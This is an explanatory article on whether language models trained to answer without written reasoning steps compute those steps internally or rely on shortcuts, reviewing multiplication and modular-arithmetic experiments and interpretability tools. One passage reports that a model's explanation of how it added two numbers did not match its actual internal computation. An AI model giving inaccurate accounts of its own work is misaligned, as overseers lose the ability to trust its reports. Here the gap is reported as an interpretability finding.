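# Do models trained to reason without writing their steps carry out those steps internally, or learn shortcuts?

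## What it means to reason without writing the steps

A language model uses implicit reasoning when it answers a question that takes several steps without writing any of them down. With an explicit chain of thought, the model writes its intermediate steps as text before answering. Written steps help a great deal with arithmetic and logic, but producing them takes time and computing power, so researchers have looked for ways to train models that can leave them out.

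Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) tried this on multiplication in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*. For a product of two five-digit numbers, the written steps typically took up 75 tokens (the words or fragments of text a model reads and writes) and the answer took up 11. GPT-2 Medium, a small model from OpenAI, got 2% of these products right after training on questions and answers alone. A system built from the same model, with access to the written steps only during training, got 96% right.

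A model that scores 96% might carry out the unwritten steps internally, use a different sound method, or rely on rules that happen to work for problems like those it has seen before. To tell which, we need to know something about what happens inside the network.

### One pass through the network

These models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind GPT, Claude and Llama. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. According to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, the largest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens and 1,600 numbers in each vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. Each layer does two things, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Attention moves information between token positions, so the vector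 at "34" can take in information about the "12" before it. The MLP, a block of artificial neurons, then reworks each vector separately.

The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. The network uses the top layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of those tokens becomes the output. The full computation from input to output is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.

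Within a forward pass, a hidden state can draw only on the layer below it, at its own position and earlier ones. A step that needs the result of another must therefore happen in a later layer. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Ceiling of a Task* that information travels at most L steps in a network with L layers. A longer question adds more positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't allow more sequential steps.

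Writing tokens gets around the limit. *Supervised Chain of Thought* (2024) compares transformers with recurrent networks, an older design that passes its hidden state from one time step to the next. A transformer passes hidden states only upwards. A value that has reached the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token, which the next pass reads as input, so a model that writes a hundred tokens runs a hundred passes in sequence. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth can use T written steps to solve any problem that a logic circuit of size T can solve. The chain has to grow with the problem, however. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal found that a number of steps logarithmic in the input length adds little,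 while a number proportional to it adds real power on sequential problems.

He and colleagues tested the limit on a shuffling problem, in which a model gets a list of rearrangements of five objects and must find the single rearrangement they combine into. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each item solved lists of every length, from 8 items to 128. Transformers that had to answer at once did well only when the list was short for their number of layers, and did no better than guessing on longer lists. Deeper networks stayed accurate on longer lists than shallower ones did.

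Not every task with many written steps is like that, though. Some steps may be written in sequence even though they don't depend on each other, and a shallow network could do those at the same time.

### Three ways to reach 408

The schoolbook method for 12 × 34 multiplies 12 by 4 and by 30, then adds the results: 48 + 360 = 408. A model that carried out these steps internally would hold 48 and 360 somewhere in its hidden states. Both could appear in the same layer, since neither depends on the other, but the sum would have to come in a later layer.

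One can also compute 12 × 34 by multiplying digit by digit and adding the results in columns. The units column gets 2 × 4 = 8, the tens column gets 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and the hundreds column gets 1 × 3 = 3, which makes 8 + 100 + 300 = 408. This method is just as exact and works for numbers of any length. But it never produces the partial products 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, so someone who looked for them inside a network that used this method would not find them.

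One can also estimate the answer. 12 × 34 is somewhat less than 12 × 35, which is 420, and it must end in 8 because 2 × 4 = 8. The likely candidates are then 418 and 408, and someone with a decent feel for size can pick 408. With five-digit factors, thousands of numbers of roughly the right size share the correct last digit, so the method is hardly better than guessing.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One pathway produces a sum "near 92", while another uses something like a memorized table for last digits, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model generates an explanation that involves adding the ones and carrying the 1. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model doesn't use this method, which is the one people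 write about. So a model's explanation of its arithmetic is poor evidence of how it computed the answer.

The line between a set of heuristics and an algorithm is less sharp than it looks in the multiplication example. The method for 36 + 59 combines an estimate of the sum with a correct last digit, which gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than five. If the estimates are always that close for two-digit numbers, the method is exact for those numbers, though it may still fail on longer ones.

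*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a cleaner case of an unfamiliar but sound method. It describes a component of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that represents a number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on. To add 6 and 8, the component adds the remainders for each divisor in parallel, getting 0 for division by 2, 4 for division by 5 and 4 for division by 10. Together with the remainder for 100, these identify the sum as 14. When the researchers changed the remainders while the model was working out which month comes sixteen months after August, the month in its answer changed. They had to amplify the signal to many times its natural strength to get this effect, so they call their account incomplete.

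### Tools for looking inside

Researchers in this field mainly use three tools. The first is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from hidden states. For multiplication, a researcher could record the hidden states at one layer over thousands of problems, train a simple classifier to predict the last digit of the first partial product, and then test it on new problems. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gave the open model Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The prompts never name the country, but from layer 12 upwards a probe could predict it at the last token with 92 to 100% accuracy. The model did not use this information at that position.

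The logit lens, introduced in nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT*, needs no training. It applies the network's final output step to a hidden state from a middle layer, which gives the token the network would predict if it stopped there. In one of the post's examples, the text ended at "an aut". The middle layers predicted "oreceptor" as the continuation, and the later layers predicted "oregressive". In the multiplication case, one would look for "48" appearing in the layers before "408". According to the post, the lens gives only a partial view. It will not show a value that the network stores in a form unlike its output vocabulary.

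Activation patching tests what a hidden state does by changing it. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies all or part of a hidden state from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes. Suppose a hidden state in the run on 12 × 34 holds the partial product 48 (12 × 4), and the researcher overwrites it with the 60 (15 × 4) from a run on 15 × 74. The answer should become 60 + 360 = 420. Neither problem has that answer, and copying over a factor would not produce it either (15 × 34 is 510), so an answer of 420 would be good evidence that the network adds up partial products.

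Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the model's internal features for Texas and switched on those for California, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento".

### Three views, and two meanings of "shortcut"

A definition of implicit reasoning can assume that models carry out steps internally. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a process in which the model first generates a hidden trace of internal states and then an answer based on that trace. Every network has internal states, so this is always true in a weak sense. The dispute is over whether those states amount to steps. Deng and colleagues were more careful. They optimized the whole system for correct answers only in the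 last stage of training, and noted that its internal reasoning might then drift away from the written procedure. The same concern applies to stepwise internalization, a training method that deletes the written steps a few tokens at a time until only the question and answer remain.

There are three main views of what such training produces. The first is that the model's layers compute the same intermediate values it previously wrote out, and later layers use them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a transformer can learn to do this on one simple task, deciding whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. The second, sceptical view is that the model learns shortcuts, rules that give right answers on familiar problems without computing the required intermediate values. The third is that it learns a parallel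 solution, an exact procedure that needs fewer sequential steps than the written one.

The literature uses the word "shortcut" in two nearly opposite senses. Pan, Liang and colleagues' survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) uses it for a surface correlation that mimics reasoning while skipping the computation. For example, a model might link Dallas directly to Austin because the two words often occur together. In Liu, Ash and colleagues' *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), a shortcut reproduces a process of T steps exactly, for every input of that length, in a network with far fewer than T layers.

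For example, a model might be given a long list of instructions, each either "flip the switch" or "leave it", and asked whether a light that was off at the start is on at the end. It could follow the switch through every instruction, or it could count the flips and check whether the number is odd. A single transformer layer is enough for the second method, because attention can count over all positions at once.

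For processes without such a trick, Liu and colleagues use a more general construction. Each instruction is a rule that turns one state into another, and two neighbouring rules can be combined into one. Eight instructions become four combined rules, then two, then one, so eight instructions take three rounds and a thousand take about ten. Many processes need only a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence, but shuffles of five objects need more layers as the sequence grows, unless a long-standing conjecture about circuits is false.

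It seems best to reserve "shortcut" for the unreliable rule and "parallel solution" for the exact procedure, but the distinction is less clear in trained networks than in theory. Although an exact parallel solution exists, the solutions that Liu and colleagues' transformers learned often failed on input lengths absent from training.

### Four tests

A researcher should find different things inside a network and in its answers depending on which view is correct. Four tests reveal most of these differences: whether one can read out the intermediate value, whether changing it changes the answer, whether each value appears before the step that needs it, and whether the method still works on facts the model has never combined before and on problems longer than those in its training.

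| Test | The steps move inside | The model learns shortcuts | The model learns a parallel solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading out the value | 48 and 360 are readable | They are absent, or readable only as a by-product of the inputs | 48 and 360 may be absent; other values, such as column totals, are readable |
| Changing the value | Putting 60 in place of 48 gives 420 | No predictable effect, since the answer does not depend on it | No effect for 48; a predictable effect for the procedure's own values |
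| Order of appearance | Partial products come in earlier layers than their sum | No particular order | The procedure's own order, with many values at once and few rounds |
| New facts and longer problems | Works on new facts, and on longer problems until the layers run out | Fails when the familiar pattern is gone | Works on new facts; on longer problems it depends on the procedure and on how well training taught it |

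Searching a network only for 48 and 360 cannot distinguish a shortcut from a parallel solution, because the search may find nothing in either case. Finding a parallel solution requires guessing what else the network might be computing and searching for that, and a failed search may only mean that the guess was wrong. Behaviour on new problems is then a better guide. Problems with new facts are a fairer test than longer problems, because even a network that carries out every step will fail when a problem needs more dependent steps than the network has layers.

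A network can also carry out the steps and use a shortcut at the same time. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found two-step reasoning through Texas and, in the same forward pass, a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

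## The view that the steps move inside the network

The strongest evidence for this view comes from multi-digit multiplication. The same written procedure works for every problem, and there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, far too many to memorize from training sets of under a million examples. A small network that first learns to write the steps, and then has them removed from its training, gets nearly all nine-digit products right, while the same network trained only on questions and answers gets none right.

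### Deleting the steps during training

Deng and colleagues first tried this in 2023 with a three-part system. A teacher model learned to write out the steps, an emulator learned to predict some of the teacher's hidden states from the question alone, and a student learned to produce the answer from those states. The teacher has a hidden state at every layer for every token of its steps, so the researchers had to choose which ones to pass on. They took a diagonal, from the bottom layer at the first token of the steps to the top layer near the last token. With GPT-2 Small multiplying four-digit numbers, the diagonal gave 100% accuracy on validation problems. Using the states of all layers at the first token, before the teacher has worked anything out, gave 30%, about what the model gets with no help.

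Stepwise internalization uses a single model, without a teacher or emulator. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, start with a model that writes its steps, then delete the steps one symbol at a time from the front. For 12 × 34, the steps are "8 4 + 0 6 3", which is 48 + 360 with each number's digits reversed so that the units come first. They delete the 8 first, then the 4, and after six deletions only the question and answer are left. Once the 48 is gone, the model must still write 360 and then the sum, 408, so it has to get the 48 from its hidden states or find the sum another way.

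In symbols, let x be the question, z₁ to zₘ the tokens of the steps, and y the answer. Training begins by minimizing

−log P(y, z₁, …, zₘ | x),

which is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct steps and answer. After s deletions it minimizes

−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x).

A deleted token no longer appears in the text or counts in the loss. The second formula rewards the model only for producing the correct remaining text, regardless of how it computes that text internally, so it gives no specific reward for keeping the deleted value in the hidden states.

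The number of deleted tokens follows a fixed schedule, s(t) = ⌊Δt/T⌋, where t is the number of training updates so far, T is the number of updates in an epoch (one pass through the training data), and Δ is the number of tokens deleted per epoch. For multiplication, Δ was 8. The steps for multiplying two nine-digit numbers take up 246 tokens, so deleting them all takes about 31 epochs.

Each deletion changes the task suddenly, which made training unstable in early experiments. One cause was the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. It scales each update using running estimates from past updates, and after a deletion those estimates no longer fit the task. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimizer at every deletion.

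They also added removal smoothing, which deletes a random number of extra tokens, o, with probability proportional to exp(−λo). With λ = 4, it deletes one or more extra tokens 2% of the time. This gives the model some practice at the next stage before that stage begins.

Both smoothing and the reset mattered. In multiplication of seven-digit numbers, accuracy fell to zero and did not recover after about 50 deletions without smoothing, and after around 100 without the reset. With both measures, accuracy still fell to zero once, but it recovered. Training failed when 16 tokens were deleted per epoch instead of 8. Of two runs on nine-digit numbers that differed only in their random seed, one solved the task and the other did not. A model may well fail to learn to carry out internally the steps deleted from its training text.

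### What the trained models can do

The table gives the share of new multiplication problems that GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 117 million parameters, answered exactly right.

| Training | 4×4 digits | 5×5 digits | 7×7 digits | 9×9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stepwise internalization | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Teacher and emulator (2023) | 97% | 10% | not reported | not reported |
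| Questions and answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

On nine-digit factors, the model without written steps was about as accurate as the one that wrote them and answered 11 times as fast.

In 2023, Deng and colleagues suspected that depth was the limit, because the method that worked for the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium on multiplying five-digit numbers left the 12-layer GPT-2 Small at 10% accuracy. Stepwise internalization later raised the 12-layer model to 95%, so 12 layers were enough and the earlier low score came from the training method.

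Still, 12 layers cannot work through 246 written tokens one after another in a single forward pass. The model runs a separate pass for each digit of its answer, but that makes only about 18 passes. So the network cannot be turning each written token into its own internal step, as the most literal version of this view holds. It must do many of the steps in parallel or replace them with something shorter. Doing them in parallel is plausible, since the nine rows of a long multiplication don't depend on each other.

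The format of the written steps also seems to matter little. Deng and colleagues tried adding the rows in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, instead of adding one row at a time. The model reached 95% accuracy on nine-digit factors and, like the main version, failed to absorb all the steps for eleven-digit ones. If the model simply replayed the text internally, this format might have helped, because its chain of dependent additions is shorter.

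The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, are weaker. Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, got 51% right after stepwise internalization, compared with 68% when it wrote its steps and 38% when it was trained without them. Stepwise internalization kept a bit less than half of the benefit of writing the steps. It kept almost none of the benefit for Phi-3 3.8B, a smaller model from Microsoft, which got 31% right after internalization, compared with 74% with written steps and 28% when trained without them.

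The steps for a typical test problem take up only 24 tokens, a tenth as many as for nine-digit multiplication, so length can't be the reason. A likelier reason is that multiplication always follows the same procedure, while each word problem requires the model to work out which operations to perform. The order of steps can also vary. For example, a problem about 30 history books and 25 literature books allows both 30 + 25 and 25 + 30. Deng and colleagues had to let their 2023 emulator represent several such paths at once, which raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy on validation problems from 11% to 20%.

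### Inside a two-layer multiplier

High accuracy on new problems rules out memorization but doesn't show what the network computes. In 2025 a group of researchers examined the inner workings of the smallest network for which stepwise internalization worked and ordinary training failed. It had two layers and four attention heads (the parts of a layer that each draw information from selected positions). They trained it from scratch on 80,800 multiplication problems with four-digit factors, so that nothing learned from ordinary text could complicate the analysis. After 13 epochs it got all 1,000 test problems right. The same architecture, trained on the same problems without steps, got about 1% right.

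The group suspected that the successful network works by columns. Write a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃ for the digits of the first factor from the units up, and b₀ to b₃ for those of the second. Column k collects every product of two digits whose positions add up to k, along with whatever the column below carries over:

ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ (over all i + j = k) + the carry from column k − 1.

The last digit of this running sum is digit k of the answer, and the remaining digits form the next carry. The method works as follows for 8331 × 5015.

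| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum ĉₖ | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 = 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 = 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 = 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 = 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 8×0 = 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 8×5 = 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

From the bottom up, the digits spell 41,779,965.

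Columns 2 and 3 both produce the answer digit 9, but one carries 1 and the other carries 4, so the network can't determine the carry from the digits already in the answer. To get column 4 right, it has to account for the digit products in that column and all lower ones, which make up 13 of the 16 products in the problem. The group calls this a long-range dependency because one output digit depends on many input digits spread across the sequence.

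They found evidence that the internalized network handles these dependencies. They measured how strongly each input digit affects the score of each output digit, and found the long-range effects that multiplication requires. They also trained linear probes, which predict a number from a weighted sum of the entries in a hidden state, and the probes recovered the running sums. The network trained without steps lacked the dependencies.

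The network's attention patterns suggest how it gathers the products. In the first layer, attention at each position picks out a pair of digits, one from each factor, and that position's hidden state stores information about the pair. In the second layer, the position that produces an answer digit collects the pairs needed for that digit from earlier positions. These connections form a small tree, with the answer digit at the root, earlier positions as branches and input digits as leaves. For column 2 in the example, the tree would have to bring in 1×0, 3×1 and 3×5 from the column itself, and 1×1, 3×5 and 1×5 from the columns below to calculate the carry.

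Attention can only add vectors, so it cannot multiply 3 by 5 on its own. A head that attends to both digits produces a weighted sum of their vectors. If the ten digit vectors are suitably arranged, each pair of digits gives a recognizable sum, which later parts of the network can convert into the product. The set of all such sums is a Minkowski sum, which can be pictured as ten small copies of one arrangement of points, each centred on a point of another.

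The network represents digits with a Fourier code, a combination of waves that repeat every ten, five and two digits. The five-digit wave places the digits on the corners of a regular pentagon, where 3 and 8 share a corner. The two-digit wave separates odd digits from even ones, so it distinguishes 3 from 8. Together, these two waves arrange the digits in a prism with a pentagon at each end.

These waves explain a median of 84% of the variation in the network's digit embeddings (the vectors for the digits as they enter the first layer) and 99% in its final hidden states. Five waves fitted to ten points would explain about 56% of the variation even in random numbers, so the 84% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, but the 99% figure is hard to attribute to chance.

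### Columns inside, rows in the text

The steps in the training text multiplied row by row. For 8331 × 5015, they gave 8331 × 5 = 41,655, then 8331 × 10 = 83,310, then the running total, 124,965. The hundreds digit of 5015 added a row of zeros, and the last row was 41,655,000. The steps did not include the column sums 16, 19, 49, 27, 17 and 41.

Comparing the probe results with the training text suggests that the network computes intermediate values, but not the ones in that text. However, finding column sums with a probe doesn't rule out row totals, and the network might hold both. The two methods also overlap, since each depends on the same 16 single-digit products.

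It is fairly natural, though, for a network to end up using column sums, because it writes the answer from the units up and each column sum gives exactly one digit. Row totals are useful when they can be written down. As training removes the rows from the text, the loss measures only how well the network predicts what follows them.

The 2023 system also drifted from the teacher's written steps on word problems. Before the final stage of training, Deng and colleagues could translate the emulator's predicted states back into words, which looked like the teacher's steps. The system, built on GPT-2 Medium, then got 9% of the validation problems right. The final stage raised accuracy to 22%, but the translated words no longer made sense. When the researchers froze the emulator to keep it to the teacher's steps, accuracy reached only 13%.

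In multiplication, the steps move inside the network only in a loose sense. The network seems to hold values that a person would recognize as steps, such as digit products, running sums and carries, but they belong to a different version of the procedure. This makes the view close to the rival view that networks learn a different but exact method.

### Why ordinary training stalls

The two-layer network is large enough to carry out the whole method, since it does so after stepwise internalization, but ordinary training does not produce this ability. The network trained without steps got about 81% of individual digits right but only 1% of complete answers. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got about 19% of complete answers right (0.81 to the eighth power). Instead, it learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then stopped improving on the middle digits, where its errors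 were concentrated.

The middle digits of a product are harder to predict because they are more sensitive to changes in the input. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds that they change most readily when a single input digit changes. In the same paper, small transformers trained to multiply binary numbers without written steps failed mainly on these digits, even when they predicted the digits at both ends exactly.

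Networks that do learn to multiply also tend to learn the first and last digits of the answer before the middle ones. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers learned to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit. They learned the units digit quickly and, at the same time, learned the other digits from the highest down, whereas a person would learn to work from the units up.

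The group that examined the two-layer network tested its diagnosis by giving the network a hint. They attached a small linear predictor to two attention heads in the second layer and penalized it whenever it missed the running sum:

L = L_answer + λ · (average of (predicted ĉₖ − true ĉₖ)² over both heads and all eight columns).

Here L_answer is the usual loss on the answer, and λ sets the weight of the hint. With this auxiliary loss and no written steps at any point, the same two-layer network reached 99%. It again learned the ends first and worked inwards, with column 5 last. Its attention also formed trees like those of the internalized network, but one head attended to all the necessary digits at once, so the two mechanisms are similar but perhaps not identical.

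The network computes the running sums, as expected, because this training requires them. The more informative result is that a hint about columns worked in place of the entire written procedure, which goes row by row. The written steps may have helped mainly by getting training past a point where it would otherwise get stuck, and the network wouldn't need to keep the steps for that.

### How low is the baseline?

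The case for internalization depends partly on how badly networks do without the steps, and published accuracies for multiplying four-digit numbers this way range from 1% to 95%. Deng and colleagues report 29% for GPT-2 Small, while the two-layer network reached about 1%. But GPT-2 Small has six times as many layers, had already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, and saw 808,000 problems instead of 80,800.

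Depth alone doesn't explain the gap, because a 12-layer network in the later study also stayed at 1%. The remaining possible explanations are the earlier training on text and the larger number of problems, but no experiment here changes one while keeping the other fixed. Model size doesn't predict the baseline well either. In the 2023 paper, GPT-2 Medium reached 76% and the larger GPT-2 Large only 34%.

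The layout of the problem can matter even more. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer networks from scratch on a million four-digit problems, with no written steps. When the digits were adjacent, the network got 1% right. With a space token between the digits, three runs got 89%, 80% and 78%. They suggest that the space gives the network a position it can use solely to prepare the next digit. They have not yet tested this against other explanations, and the result without spaces comes from a single run.

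| Network | Starting point | Training problems | 4×4 accuracy without step supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | pretrained on text | 808,000 | 29% |
| GPT-2 Medium, 24 layers | pretrained on text | 808,000 | 76% |
| GPT-2 Large, 36 layers | pretrained on text | 808,000 | 34% |
| Two layers | from scratch | 80,800 | about 1% |
| Six layers, digits adjacent | from scratch | 1,000,000 | 1% |
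| Six layers, spaces between digits | from scratch | 1,000,000 | 89% |

The fifth row suggests that a larger training set alone would not have made the two-layer network succeed. The comparison is loose, though, because the six-layer networks wrote the highest digit first and the two-layer network wrote the units digit first.

Models can also learn multiplication from other training data that leaves out the steps. MathGLM, a family of arithmetic models, trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems. According to Deng and colleagues, it reached 80% accuracy on four-digit factors with 100 million parameters and 95% with 2 billion. They also cite a method designed for arithmetic that got GPT-2 Small to multiply factors of up to fourteen digits, again using mixed difficulties and no written steps. The contrast between 99% and 0% on nine-digit factors is therefore a fair comparison of two ways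 to train the same model on the same problems, but it doesn't show that a network has to see the steps to learn the computation.

### Changing the carry

The evidence from the two-layer network is limited. The probes show that the running sum can be read from the network, but the network may not use it. Attention patterns show where information can travel, but not what the network does with it. The account identifies digit pairs, running sums and digit codes without tracing every operation that turns one into the next.

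Satariyan and colleagues used activation patching on their own network. They paired problems in which a column's digit products had the same total but the incoming carry was different, then copied the hidden state at the space before that column's digit from one problem into the other. In the example above, column 3 has products totaling 48 and a carry of 1, so the network writes the 9 of 49. If the copied state came from a problem with the same total and a carry of 5, the network should write the 3 of 53 instead.

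For column 3, copying a state from a problem with a carry of 5 into one with a carry of 10 changed the digit as predicted in 46% of cases after the third of the six layers, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Copying the state at any other position after the third layer or later had almost no effect.

The carry also appears before the digit that depends on it. In the middle layers, the hidden states at this position form a ring, arranged by the size of the carry. By the last layer the ring is gone, and the states group by the digit the network is about to write. Because this network writes the highest digit first, it hasn't yet written the lower digits and can't read the carry from them.

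In columns 4 to 6, copying the single state transferred the carry only partly. In column 4, the carry seems to form first at the neighbouring position and then move to its own. The test also can't separate the carry from the running sum, since the paired problems have the same products and differ in both. This hardly matters for whether networks compute intermediate values, because both are part of the column method.

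A more important limitation is that Satariyan and colleagues never trained their network on written steps. Their result shows that a transformer can compute and use carries within its layers when it multiplies. This makes it more plausible that the internalized network does the same, but confirming it would require repeating the test on that network.

In the odd-or-even task that Huang and colleagues used for their proof, the written steps do move inside the network. Their experiment had 16 selected bits out of 30. The written steps combine the bits in pairs, which gives 8 values, then 4, then 2, then the answer. Training deleted one of these levels at a time. After each deletion the loss jumped and soon returned to nearly zero, and at the end the four-layer network got every validation problem right. Each layer then carried out one level of the steps, and at every point its attention settled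 on exactly the two values it had to combine.

However, the researchers gave the network a lot of help. They fixed in advance which layer would work on which level, restricted what each position could attend to, and left blank positions where the deleted values had been. This gave the written values an obvious place inside the network. An ordinary transformer that learns multiplication has no such setup, which may be one reason it develops its own intermediate values instead of the written ones.

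### The "mirage" objection

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes the explanation that multiplication is hard because it inherently involves long-range dependency. He argues that the dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line and giving them to a network that must handle the whole line in a fixed number of layers. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits and a carry.

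To show this, he lays out two binary numbers as a grid, with the product of bit i of one and bit j of the other in cell (i, j). At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, where they add up, and any carry passes to the next cell. Each cell's update depends only on its immediate neighbours. A tiny network with 321 parameters learned this local rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. By applying the rule repeatedly, the network multiplied every tested pair of numbers correctly, up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest in training. Small transformers with the same grid also learned the single step perfectly, but made errors when repeating it on larger grids.

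Wei considers stepwise internalization and the auxiliary loss partial fixes. He argues that they help the network somewhat with the order of steps but leave the numbers in a line. His experiments don't examine the two-layer network or test whether it holds running sums, so they neither support nor weaken that finding.

Wei's demonstration also depends on choices that make the problem easier. The grid already contains all the products of single bits, the experiments use only binary numbers, and the network gets as many rounds as the numbers require, about 4,100 for the longest. The network also trains on the correct next state from randomly chosen points in the procedure, which is a form of step supervision. A transformer that must produce each digit in one forward pass has no such rounds, and Wei accepts that the dependency is real for such a network.

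His grid even collects its values by column. The first column gathers the products for each position of the answer and passes on the carries, much as the running sums do.

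## The view that models learn shortcuts

A model trained only on questions and answers never sees any written steps that it could learn to carry out internally. The best evidence that such models rely on shortcuts comes from chains of very simple sums. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on these chains and found that a seemingly minor change in the training data determined whether the networks computed the intermediate values. They chose arithmetic because its answers can't be guessed from word associations, such as the one between Dallas and Austin.

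Each problem is a list of equations, such as a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b, followed by a request for the value of the last variable. Every equation after the first combines the previous variable with one new number. All results are taken modulo 23, which keeps them between 0 and 22 (25 becomes 2, and −1 becomes 22). Every number is then a single token and the arithmetic is easy, so wrong answers mostly come from trouble following the chain of equations.

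The main network was a 12-layer GPT-2, trained from scratch on problems of one to five steps. The training set had 25,000 different templates for each length from two to five. Lin and colleagues picked the variable names at random so that alphabetical order would not reveal the order of the steps. They also removed test problems that began with the same series of equations as a training problem, since the network might have memorized the results. When each template appeared with only one set of names in training, the network could not solve the same template with other names, but two sets were enough to fix this.

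### When the equations come in order

With the equations always in order, the network got every test problem of up to five steps right. It also got 99% of six-step problems and almost 90% of seven-step problems right, although it had never trained on problems that long.

When researchers used activation patching to change the first number in a problem, the hidden states that mattered for the answer were near the end of each equation, and in deeper layers for later equations. This pattern is expected if the network finishes one step and passes the result up to the next.

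An experiment tested what the network passes on by changing the numbers in two ways. In a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d, the value of d is 15. Changing the start to a=4+1, d=a+10 leaves d at 15, while a=4+1, d=a+4 makes it 9. After the second equation, hidden states copied from the run with d=9 still affected the answer, but those copied from the changed run with d=15 had little effect, even though a and the number added to it were both different. So the network carries forward the value of d rather than the numbers that produced it.

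The researchers also restricted how far back each token could attend. An equation takes up six tokens, and with a window of six tokens the network could no longer solve five-step problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached the result of the previous equation.

Unlike the two-layer multiplication network trained in the ordinary way, this network learned to compute and use intermediate values without seeing written steps for a longer problem. One possible reason is that its training set included one-step problems, which let it learn a single step before it had to chain several.

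### When the order varies

Lin and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on equations in shuffled order. It still solved every two-step problem, but its accuracy fell to 87% for three steps, 57% for four and 43% for five, even when the test equations were in forward order. On five-step problems, it scored 38% with reversed equations and 37% with randomly ordered ones.

The errors were concentrated in problems where an equation subtracts the variable from the number, as in b=3−a. If a=6+2, b=3−a and c=4+b, then a is 8, b is 3−8 = −5, which is 18 modulo 23, and c is 4+18 = 22. A network that ignores the variables and applies each equation's plus or minus sign to its number would calculate 6+2−3+4 = 9, which would be correct if the second equation were b=a−3.

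The table gives the network's accuracy on problems in forward order. Guessing would give about 4%.

| Length of problem | No subtracted variable | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 100% | 83% | 35% |
| 4 steps | 100% | 33% | 8% |
| 5 steps | 92% | 20% | 4% |

Each equation after the first had a one-in-four chance of subtracting the variable, so only about 32% of five-step problems contain no such equation. Those problems account for most of the network's correct answers at that length, where its overall accuracy is around 40%. The network nearly always solves them but does little better than guess on the rest.

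Chaining the numbers also explains why the order of the equations made little difference at test time, since 6+2−3+4 and 4−3+6+2 are equal. By contrast, the accuracy of the network trained on ordered equations varied only slightly with the number of subtracted variables in seven-step problems, as it should if the network works out each value in turn.

When no equation subtracts a variable, chaining is exact, works in any order and lets the network add all the numbers at once, so it is a parallel solution for those problems. It becomes a shortcut when the network also applies it to problems where an equation does subtract a variable.

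An exact version for all problems exists too. Write each equation as

vₖ = sₖvₖ₋₁ + nₖ,

where nₖ is the new number with its sign, and sₖ is −1 if the equation subtracts the variable and +1 if it doesn't. In the first equation there is no earlier variable, so n₁ is simply its result. The last value is then

vₘ = Σ nₖ · sₖ₊₁ · sₖ₊₂ · … · sₘ.

Each number changes sign once for every later equation that subtracts a variable. In the example, the 8 from 6+2 changes sign once, which gives −8+3+4 = −1, or 22 modulo 23. A network can find the signs by counting if the equations are in order, but if they are shuffled, it must first follow the variables from one equation to the next to find out which equations come later.

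### Is the successful network taking a shortcut too?

Lin and colleagues conclude that language models acquire implicit reasoning through shortcuts, even in the case of the network trained on ordered equations. They argue that this network never has to keep track of variables. The variable in each equation always comes from the equation just before it, so the network can apply the operations in sequence without using the names. They reserve the term "true reasoning" for finding the right variable and then computing with it.

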